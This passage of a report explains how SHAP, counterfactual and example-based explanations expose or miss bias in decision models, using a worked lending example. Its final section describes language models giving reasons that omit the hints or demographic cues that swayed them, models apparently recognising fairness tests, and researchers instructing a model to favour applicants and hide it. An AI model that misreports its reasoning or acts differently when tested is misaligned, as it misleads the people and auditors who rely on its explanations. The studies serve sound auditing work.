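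Attribution is more direct when the protected attribute is an input. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applied SHAP to models for patients in opioid addiction treatment. Race ranked relatively high among the inputs for predicting who would leave treatment early, while age and ethnicity contributed less. This is good evidence that the model relied on race. But the ranking used average absolute values, which drop the plus and minus signs, so it cannot show on its own which patients the model rated as more likely to leave.

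Few applicants would want a table of such numbers, so a deployer could have a language model write the explanation as prose. The wording can then also treat groups differently. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared explanations written by language models across social groups and across versions that disclosed, withheld or swapped the protected attribute. It found 34 statistically significant differences in which inputs the explanations mentioned and six in their tone.

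### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as something an ordinary person could use without understanding the model. The ideal version changes as little as possible. To find it, software searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

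λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wanted and d is the distance between the real and altered records. The first part penalises records that miss the wanted output, and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until x′ comes close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

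d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and employment in years on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours explanations that change only a few inputs. When the researchers instead used plain squared distances on data about law students, the search told one student that a negative grade average would have produced the target score.

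For 160 of the 200 women whom the lender refused because of a career gap, removing the gap is enough to reverse the decision. The other 40 also need another change, such as a stable income. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, so that they can act on at least one. That would not help these women get a loan, because the lender approves nobody with a gap. But a woman would still learn from the counterfactuals that nothing she can change now would get her approved.

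The law school example shows how a counterfactual can expose direct bias. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for changes that would make it predict an average score for each of five students. The counterfactuals changed only the exam result for the three white students, but for the two Black students they also changed race to white.

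If the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. Race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because the search returns only some of the changes that would alter the decision. Wachter and colleagues themselves expected large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

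A deployer can combine the two approaches by counting counterfactuals, as Goethals, Martens and Calders (2022) describe in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*. They applied the method to a model that predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia. Of the foreigners predicted to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if only their foreign status had changed. No local would have benefited from becoming a foreigner. After they removed foreign status and retrained the model, counterfactuals changed national group more often for foreigners than for locals, which identified national group as a proxy for foreign status.

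The same count works for the lender, which refused 260 women and 140 men. Removing a career gap alone would reverse the decision for 160 of the women (62%) and 40 of the men (29%). This difference would be visible in a tally of all 400 refusals but not in one woman's letter.

Helping applicants can conflict with finding bias. Applicants need advice they can follow, so a deployer may filter out counterfactuals that nobody could act on. Goethals and colleagues deliberately keep them because they can reveal bias. For example, an applicant can't change their native language to English, but a counterfactual that suggests this change is strong evidence that the model's decision depends on native language.

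### Example-based explanations

An example-based explanation shows the applicant or the deployer real cases instead of numbers or hypothetical changes. The simplest procedure measures the distance d(x, xᵢ) between the applicant x and each past case xᵢ, then displays the closest few with their outcomes. Another procedure finds the training cases that most affected the output. For each case i, it retrains the model without that case and calculates f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x), where f₋ᵢ is the retrained model. Retraining thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so analysts usually approximate this difference.

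The past applicants most similar to the refused woman also have career gaps, and the lender refused them all. This shows her that the lender was consistent, but little about why it refused her. A more useful comparison is with the most similar approved applicant, who might have the same income and payment record but no gap. Unlike an artificial counterfactual, this applicant is a real person, so the lender would have to hide their identity.

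A single match can also mislead her. Men make up 360 of the 600 people the lender approved, so her match could easily be a man. She might then conclude that the lender rejected her for being a woman, even though it would also have approved a woman with his record.

The lender can use examples to check whether the rule makes sense. It could find the ten past borrowers with career gaps who most resemble the applicant and count how many repaid. If nine did, and other borrowers repaid at the same rate, the penalty has little justification. This check requires repayment records from before the rule took effect. If the lender has them, the retraining procedure could show that the penalty comes from, say, a dozen defaults at one branch.

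### Explaining the gap between groups

Each attribution so far concerns one person. An analyst can also divide the difference in approval rates between women and men among the model's inputs. To do this, the analyst calculates every applicant's Shapley values, averages each input's values separately for women and men, and subtracts one average from the other.

With independent filling, the career gap gets −0.60 for anyone who has one and +0.20 for anyone who does not, because 0.80 is 0.20 above the average of 0.60. The group averages are:

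- Women: 0.4 × (−0.60) + 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.12
- Men: 0.1 × (−0.60) + 0.9 × 0.20 = +0.12

The difference is −0.24, which matches women's approval rate of 48% minus men's of 72%. The career gap accounts for all of it and sex for none. With conditional filling, the career gap and sex account for −0.12 each. The choice of filling method changes how much of the difference is attributed to each feature, but not the total.

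Group-level attribution accounts for both the size of a penalty and how many people in each group incur it, while individual explanations leave out how common the penalty is. A missed payment might reduce an applicant's chances as much as a career gap does, so the two would look equally important in a refusal letter. But if men and women miss payments equally often, missed payments contribute nothing to the difference in their outcomes.

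It also makes a disparity harder to conceal. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero. Yet the two models agreed on more than 98% of cases, and the difference between men and women in positive predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship had risen to replace that of sex. The contributions still added up to 0.184, so the disparity remained visible, though anyone who looked only at the value for sex would have missed it.

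Group attribution can find problems even when the overall difference between groups is close to zero. The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates 10,000 loan applicants and introduces two errors, one that makes women look like safer borrowers and one that makes them look riskier. Women's average scores then match men's, but the attributions show two opposing effects. The errors do not cancel out for every woman, so some still receive worse scores than they should. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) makes the same point mathematically for models that classify medical images, and proposes training them to reduce group differences in both outputs and attributions.

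Recent work also tests whether an input's contribution is larger than chance would produce. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) used the same census data but explained the gap between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of actual high earners whom the model identified). They divided these rates by 0.5, the rate they expected from guessing, and found a difference of 0.482 in men's favour. Age added 0.430 to the gap and weekly working hours added 0.281, while marital status reduced it by 0.296. Education added 0.067, too little to distinguish from zero.

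Begley and colleagues had found that marital status widened the gap in positive predictions. The two studies used different models and inputs. They also explained different gaps, and an input that widens one gap can narrow another. A deployer therefore has to choose a fairness measure before looking for the input responsible.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add that two inputs can contribute equally to a gap but need different remedies. If an input raises approvals for both men and women but helps men more, reducing its role lowers approvals for both. If it helps men and hurts women, reducing its role raises women's approvals and lowers men's. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to select which training records to alter to shrink the gap.

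However, attributions don't predict what a remedy would do. If the lender in the loan example dropped its career-gap rule, men's approval rate would rise from 72% to 80%, because the lender would approve 40 of the 50 men who have gaps. The career gap's contribution of +0.12 to men's average might suggest that men would lose out, but it only compares them with the current average for all applicants.

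The attributions also cannot show whether a difference is legitimate. In another of the SHAP tutorial's simulations, women earn as much as men but their recorded incomes are too low. The attributions correctly identify income as the source of the disparity, but the tutorial warns that the method cannot distinguish this recording error from a real difference in earnings.

Sometimes a further experiment can narrow down the cause. The tutorial simulates a lender whose records miss some of women's defaults, and whose model can use a shopping score that is correlated with sex. The attributions trace bias to the shopping score, although the score is accurate. When the analyst adds sex as an input and retrains the model, this attribution shifts from the shopping score to sex, but the part due to women's under-recorded job histories does not shift. The analyst can then tell an error in the default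 records from an error in an input, but only if the lender has recorded applicants' sex.

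## Are explanation methods reliable enough for high-consequence decisions?

The explanation methods described the hypothetical lender's model correctly, but that model has one decisive rule. A bank, hospital or court may use a model with dozens of interacting inputs, whose explanations nobody can check against a single rule. If the explanation is wrong, an applicant may spend a year improving the wrong thing, or a regulator may clear a model that discriminates.

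### What an attribution leaves open

An auditor cannot safely conclude from a Shapley value of zero for age that a model ignores age. Suppose two models each have a single input that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Model A outputs the input itself, and model B always outputs 1. Both models have an average output of 1, and both output 1 for a person whose input is 1. The input's Shapley value for that person is the model's output minus its average output, so it is zero for both models, even though only model A uses the input.

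| Model | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Average output | Attribution at 1 | Effect of raising the input from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 3, 0 | 1 | +2 | −3 |
| D | −4, 3, 4 | 1 | +2 | +1 |

Positive attributions can be just as ambiguous. Models C and D give this person the same output and attribution, but a higher input would hurt her under C and help her under D.

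In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

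The theorem treats reading an attribution as a test between two possibilities, such as that a model responds to small changes in an applicant's age or that it ignores them. Sensitivity is the test's lowest probability of flagging a model that responds to age. Specificity is its lowest probability of clearing a model that does not. For any test that uses only the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

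A test with 90% sensitivity therefore has a specificity of at most 10%. An auditor who ignored the attributions and flagged 90% of models at random would do at least as well.

The proof applies when the model type is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks are, and when the comparison data includes people unlike her. Because the attribution depends partly on the model's outputs for those people, two models can respond to her age in opposite ways and still give it the same attribution.

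This is a worst-case result and does not show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images, and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two other methods that use only the model's behavior near the case in question did much better on some of the tabular data, but no better on images.

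Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made the inference the theorem undermines. The study took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

One remedy is to choose a precise question and then run the model many times to answer it. Suppose an auditor asks whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs will detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That takes little computation for a credit model, if the auditor can run it.

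More recent theory identifies conditions under which explanations are informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) starts from all the models that fit what a person already knows, including the decision about her. An explanation is informative if it narrows the ways those models could treat a random sample of other people. By this standard, SHAP explanations are uninformative for a decision tree of unlimited size, and counterfactual explanations are uninformative for a model that could be any smooth function, and receiving several explanations does not solve the problem.

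The same methods become informative to someone who knows that the model is simple enough. For example, if she knows that a decision tree makes only one test, the single input with a non-zero Shapley value must be the one it tests. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information such as how quickly the model's output can change. This result is more constructive than the 2022 theorem, but it helps least with complicated models, which are the ones people most want explained.

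### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance firms, and 21 said this had often happened to them. One recalled a refused loan where one method listed a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another listed it as a reason against refusing.

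The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They measured agreement between two methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order of importance and −1 if the orders are reversed. For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, but much milder in one test on images, where LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

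Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to students, researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey argued in 2026 that many of these conflicts are not errors, because the methods calculate different quantities. Two methods can be expected to agree only if they use the same comparison cases and fill in missing inputs in the same way. For example, independent and conditional filling gave the refused woman different Shapley values, but each set was correct for the quantity it calculated. A method would be at fault if it gave different rankings on repeated runs with the same settings.

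That distinction is useful to an analyst who can inspect the settings, but much less so to an applicant who receives a single ranking and may never learn which question it answers.

Other researchers try to find or create agreement between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) searches for groups of cases in which explanations agree, and traces the remaining conflicts to correlations and interactions between inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar explanations. But agreement is only weak evidence that explanations are faithful. For example, every complete method gives model A's input an attribution of zero when the input is 1, which doesn't show whether the input matters.

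Two models can also make the same decisions but have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP explanations of models that gave identical predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5. Explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. In the paper's example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one explanation attributes the rating mainly to prior convictions and the other mainly to age.

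SHAP is not necessarily at fault, because each explanation may be faithful to its own model. But a deployer who chooses between two equally accurate models also chooses the reasons people will be given. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this the Rashomon problem and concludes that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary.

### Less accurate explanations for some groups

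Many methods explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one that approximates it, as LIME does around a single case. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the simpler model makes the same prediction as the original. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race, using data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants.

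When the original model was a neural network, LIME's fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below average for one racial group of law students, and it differed by 20.6 points between men and women in the income data. With logistic regression, a simpler model that a linear imitation can match more easily, the gaps were at most 2.4 points. SHAP had no gaps when its explanation used every input, but gaps appeared when it kept only a few, as a short explanation must. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

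Such gaps can distort an investigation into bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the imitation misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for them. Suppose the lender's model approves 48% of women and 72% of men, but an imitation predicts 58% and 72%. The imitation overstates women's approvals by 10 points and gets the men's rate right, so a 24-point difference looks like 14. The selection-rate ratio appears to be 0.81, just above four-fifths, but is actually 0.67.

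Giving extra weight to cases that the first imitation got wrong narrowed LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points persisted. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit the imitation usually helped little and once widened the gap. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) identify two sources of unequal explanations besides a poor match between the explanation and the model. One is how the data represent each group, and the other is that some groups may find the advice harder to act on.

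### When the decision-maker chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the usefulness of explanations depends on whether the parties involved share the same interests. A hospital and the company that builds its diagnostic tool both want to find the tool's mistakes. A bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination have opposing interests, yet the bank usually supplies the explanation.

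The bank has a lot of discretion even without doing anything plainly dishonest. It chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and the comparison data, and can defend many combinations as reasonable. In an experiment with a standard dataset on German borrowers, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank could give a refused applicant a counterfactual about her savings and leave out one that mentions her age. When the researchers switched to another type of model that made the same decision, fewer than half of the counterfactuals still worked.

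A court could reject an absurd explanation method, but Bordt and colleagues see no objective standard for deciding which of two plausible explanations is more correct. In one of their tests on medical data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels. Pi (2023) points out in *Beyond XAI* that people can also deliberately deceive outsiders by making explanations conceal a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

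An independent examiner would have to run the bank's model to confirm that the bank's explanations describe it at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access would do better to look for discriminatory decisions directly. They add that if society is unwilling to give a deployer any discretion, it should forbid black-box models for that use and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

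### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader does not know which ones.

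An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason. In the data that Rudin used, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation that imitates a model for predicting reoffending could use race in their place and remain fairly accurate. It would then attribute a Black defendant's high-risk rating to his race, even if the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Her criticism concerns ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS works and does not settle whether its results are fair.

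Her main evidence is a short rule list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Software found the list by minimising

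(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Such an error could affect whether someone gets bail, and the defendant would struggle to spot it if the formula is secret.

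The comparison with COMPAS is less conclusive about complex models in general. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if published. But she also reports that standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones do.

Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black-box model when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for each use.

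### How much accuracy does simplicity cost?

Rudin rejects the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, but her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as income or prior arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct its data, which improved predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but she expects that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. As of 2018, she had not encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

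Interpretable models take more work to build because finding the best short rule list is computationally hard and choosing understandable inputs requires knowledge of the field. Companies that charge for each prediction also have little reason to publish a rule that anyone could apply for free. Pi reported in 2023 that using black-box models was still the dominant practice.

Newer work extends the idea to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so an explanation method applied afterwards may succeed but is not guaranteed to. It proposes designing models to be interpretable from the start. Such models matter for an employer screening CVs, because a short rule list cannot process free text.

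### Bias in simple models

Interpretable models make direct bias easy to see. For example, the first rule in the reoffending list plainly treats young men differently from young women. Indirect bias is harder to see. The list does not mention race, but prior offences correlate with it, and the four rules don't show how many Black and white defendants each one applies to. The lender's career-gap rule has the same weakness.

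Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. Its weights plainly showed the influence of being under 25 and of being African American, but the researchers warned that users could easily overlook proxies. None of the four explanation approaches they assessed had a feature for examining the effect of sensitive attributes.

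Simplicity can even create unfairness. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies rules that place applicants in broad groups and give everyone in a group the same score, as short decision trees and rules that drop an input do. The paper assumes that qualifications depend only on a person's characteristics and not on membership of a disadvantaged group, but that fewer members of that group have the characteristics that score well.

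They use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 80 places and 200 applicants who differ only in their essays. Of the 120 advantaged applicants, 60 write strong essays, as do 20 of the 80 disadvantaged applicants. The table shows the average results of four ways to fill the places.

| Admission rule | Disadvantaged students admitted | Strong writers admitted |
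|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 32 | 32 |
| Admit disadvantaged strong writers first, then draw lots | 40 | 40 |
| Ignore essays and draw lots among advantaged applicants only | 0 | 40 |
| Admit strong writers only | 20 | 80 |

The second rule is more complex than the first and better on both counts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every rule that groups together people with different qualifications can be improved in this way. The third rule illustrates their other result. Once the college stops reading essays, an applicant's group becomes a clue to writing ability, which gives the college a new reason to discriminate.

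The researchers connect this to laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. A large field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that employers' responses to applicants differed more by race after such laws took effect. Employers without the records may have relied more on race.

The theorem does not show that complex models are fairer in general. The fourth rule uses the essays fully and finds the most strong writers, but it admits fewer disadvantaged students than drawing lots. The second rule's improvement comes from treating the groups differently, which discrimination law may not allow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also point out that simplifying a model is only one way to make it interpretable. Their result is a good reason to compare group outcomes before replacing a detailed model with a simple one. In the loan example, asking why applicants had a career gap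 made the rule longer and raised women's approval rate from 48% to 64%.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Explanations are well suited to debugging, where the reader wants the truth and can check it. A developer who sees a strange input near the top of a ranking can change it, rerun the model and find out whether it matters. Rudin gives the example of a neural network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient. Despite her criticisms, she accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Günther and colleagues likewise consider uninformative explanations less of a problem in debugging and exploratory work than in legal settings.

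Explanations can also help an auditor look for differences across many decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test in which a second model is trained to predict people's protected attribute from their Shapley values alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model's treatment of people differs between groups, even if approval rates are equal. In the loan example, the career gap's Shapley value is negative for people with a gap and positive for everyone else. Predicting "woman" for a negative value and "man" for a positive one is right for 200 women and 450 men, or 650 of the 1,000 applicants. This is a sound reason to investigate the career gap, but it doesn't show whether the lender can justify the rule.

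The evidence does not support using a post-hoc explanation alone to settle a dispute about a complex model, especially if one side produced it. It also does not support certifying a model as fair because its explanations look harmless or similar across groups. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. Whether a protected attribute influences that reasoning depends on what would happen if the attribute changed, and a collection of explanations cannot show this without further assumptions about cause and effect.

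## Do language models report what drove their decisions?

An employer who pastes a CV into a chatbot and asks for a decision and a reason will get a fluent paragraph about the applicant's experience and skills. The language model writes this reason the same way it writes anything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating which token is likely to come next. Nothing in this process ensures that the reason describes the calculation behind the decision. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, describe a model's rationale as "not a record of how it reached its answer". The reason may also be unstable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that one model can give different answers, and different explanations, to identical inputs.

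Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives people a second text to inspect. The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model calculates each new token from everything before it, but it can still leave out a factor that influenced the answer.

### Changing only the name

Researchers check such reasons by adapting the experiments in which economists sent employers invented CVs. They give a model two applications that differ only in a name, a pronoun or another cue of group membership. They then compare the two decisions and see whether the model mentions the cue in its reasons for either one.

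A single changed decision could be a fluke, so researchers count changes in both directions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. In 953 pairs only the white-named applicant got through to a phone interview, and in 443 only the Black-named applicant did. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To rule out chance, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different decisions:

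(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. A response that calls the factor irrelevant still counts as citing it. They use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave open whether the shift is unfair.

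Like changing the sex field in the lender's model, a name swap would not detect a penalty for career gaps.

### Early evidence

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models on questions that invite a stereotyped answer. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that the models' step-by-step explanations often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

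*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured the omission on 30 questions from the same task by comparing how much each element of a question changed the answer with how much the explanation implied it had. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently cited what the people in the question had done, whether or not that affected the answer, and left out who the people were, even when identity had a large effect. The sample is small, but the result suggests that these explanations followed a convention about which reasons are respectable.

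*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) covers only decisions. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender in 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, to make 9,450 prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race and gender.

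Tamkin and colleagues scored these effects on a scale where a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. When they added a sentence saying that discrimination is illegal, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only about 54%. The decisions otherwise stayed close to the originals. It seemed that a deployer might remove most of the bias by adding such a sentence.

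### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Another experiment replaces the name with a hint. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a clue to one answer, such as a user's opinion or a note in the file's metadata. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the clue. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

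Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

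Many products show only the final answer, so a deployer may not see an influence that appears in the model's working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. The hint appeared in the model's working but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Anyone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

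These rates do not carry over directly to race or sex. A hint is extra text pointing to one option, while a name that suggests race or sex is a normal part of an application and may shift the decision only slightly. Developers' own reports do not supply the missing evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish some.

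### Hiring prompts that resemble real ones

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that anti-bias instructions stop working once a prompt resembles one an employer might use. They used 111 CVs from information technology workers, with names that signalled race and gender, and included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt. When the prompts contained little other context, the gaps in interview rates between race and gender groups were close to zero.

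They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each developed a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across all their tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

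Karvonen and Marks examined the models' justifications in conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap. They used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 CVs, but the model never acknowledged the applicant's race or gender in its reasoning for any of them. The sample is small, but if reading a model's reasoning revealed bias even occasionally, it should have done so in at least one of these 63 cases.

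Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors to test. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter, and software then rewrites many applications with and without each factor. The team tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

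The unmentioned factors shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority groups. The method also found factors nobody had listed in advance. QwQ-32B preferred Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, and two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

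The consistent direction of the effects is more convincing than any single figure, since a third of them had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The rewriting can also change more than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors. To test the method, the researchers planted 40 biases by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, and the method detected 34 of them.

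Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open than the other models. For one race-related factor, 67.5% of its responses mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Yet Grok still favoured Black-sounding names in hiring, so race can still affect a model's decisions even when its responses mention it.

### Tests on later models

The direction of bias has changed since 2023. Gao and colleagues ran their name-swap test on 13 models released from 2024 onwards. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points after correction for multiple tests, and the other six showed no reliable gap. Most of the later models they tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

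In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 places. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, so position in the prompt may have mattered more than the applicant's name.

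They also found that a model can often tell when it is being tested. When shown four identical profiles under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later, the models described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests, compared with 2% when the profiles varied in quality. A deployer who tests with obviously matched CVs may therefore learn little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

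*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs and found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. But scoring the same CVs again changed about 30% of Luna's top-five shortlist and 18% of Sol's, and that much variation can hide a small bias. The paper also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities without writing text and gives nearly the same scores each time. JEV's group effects were significant but tiny, at most 0.37 points out of 100.

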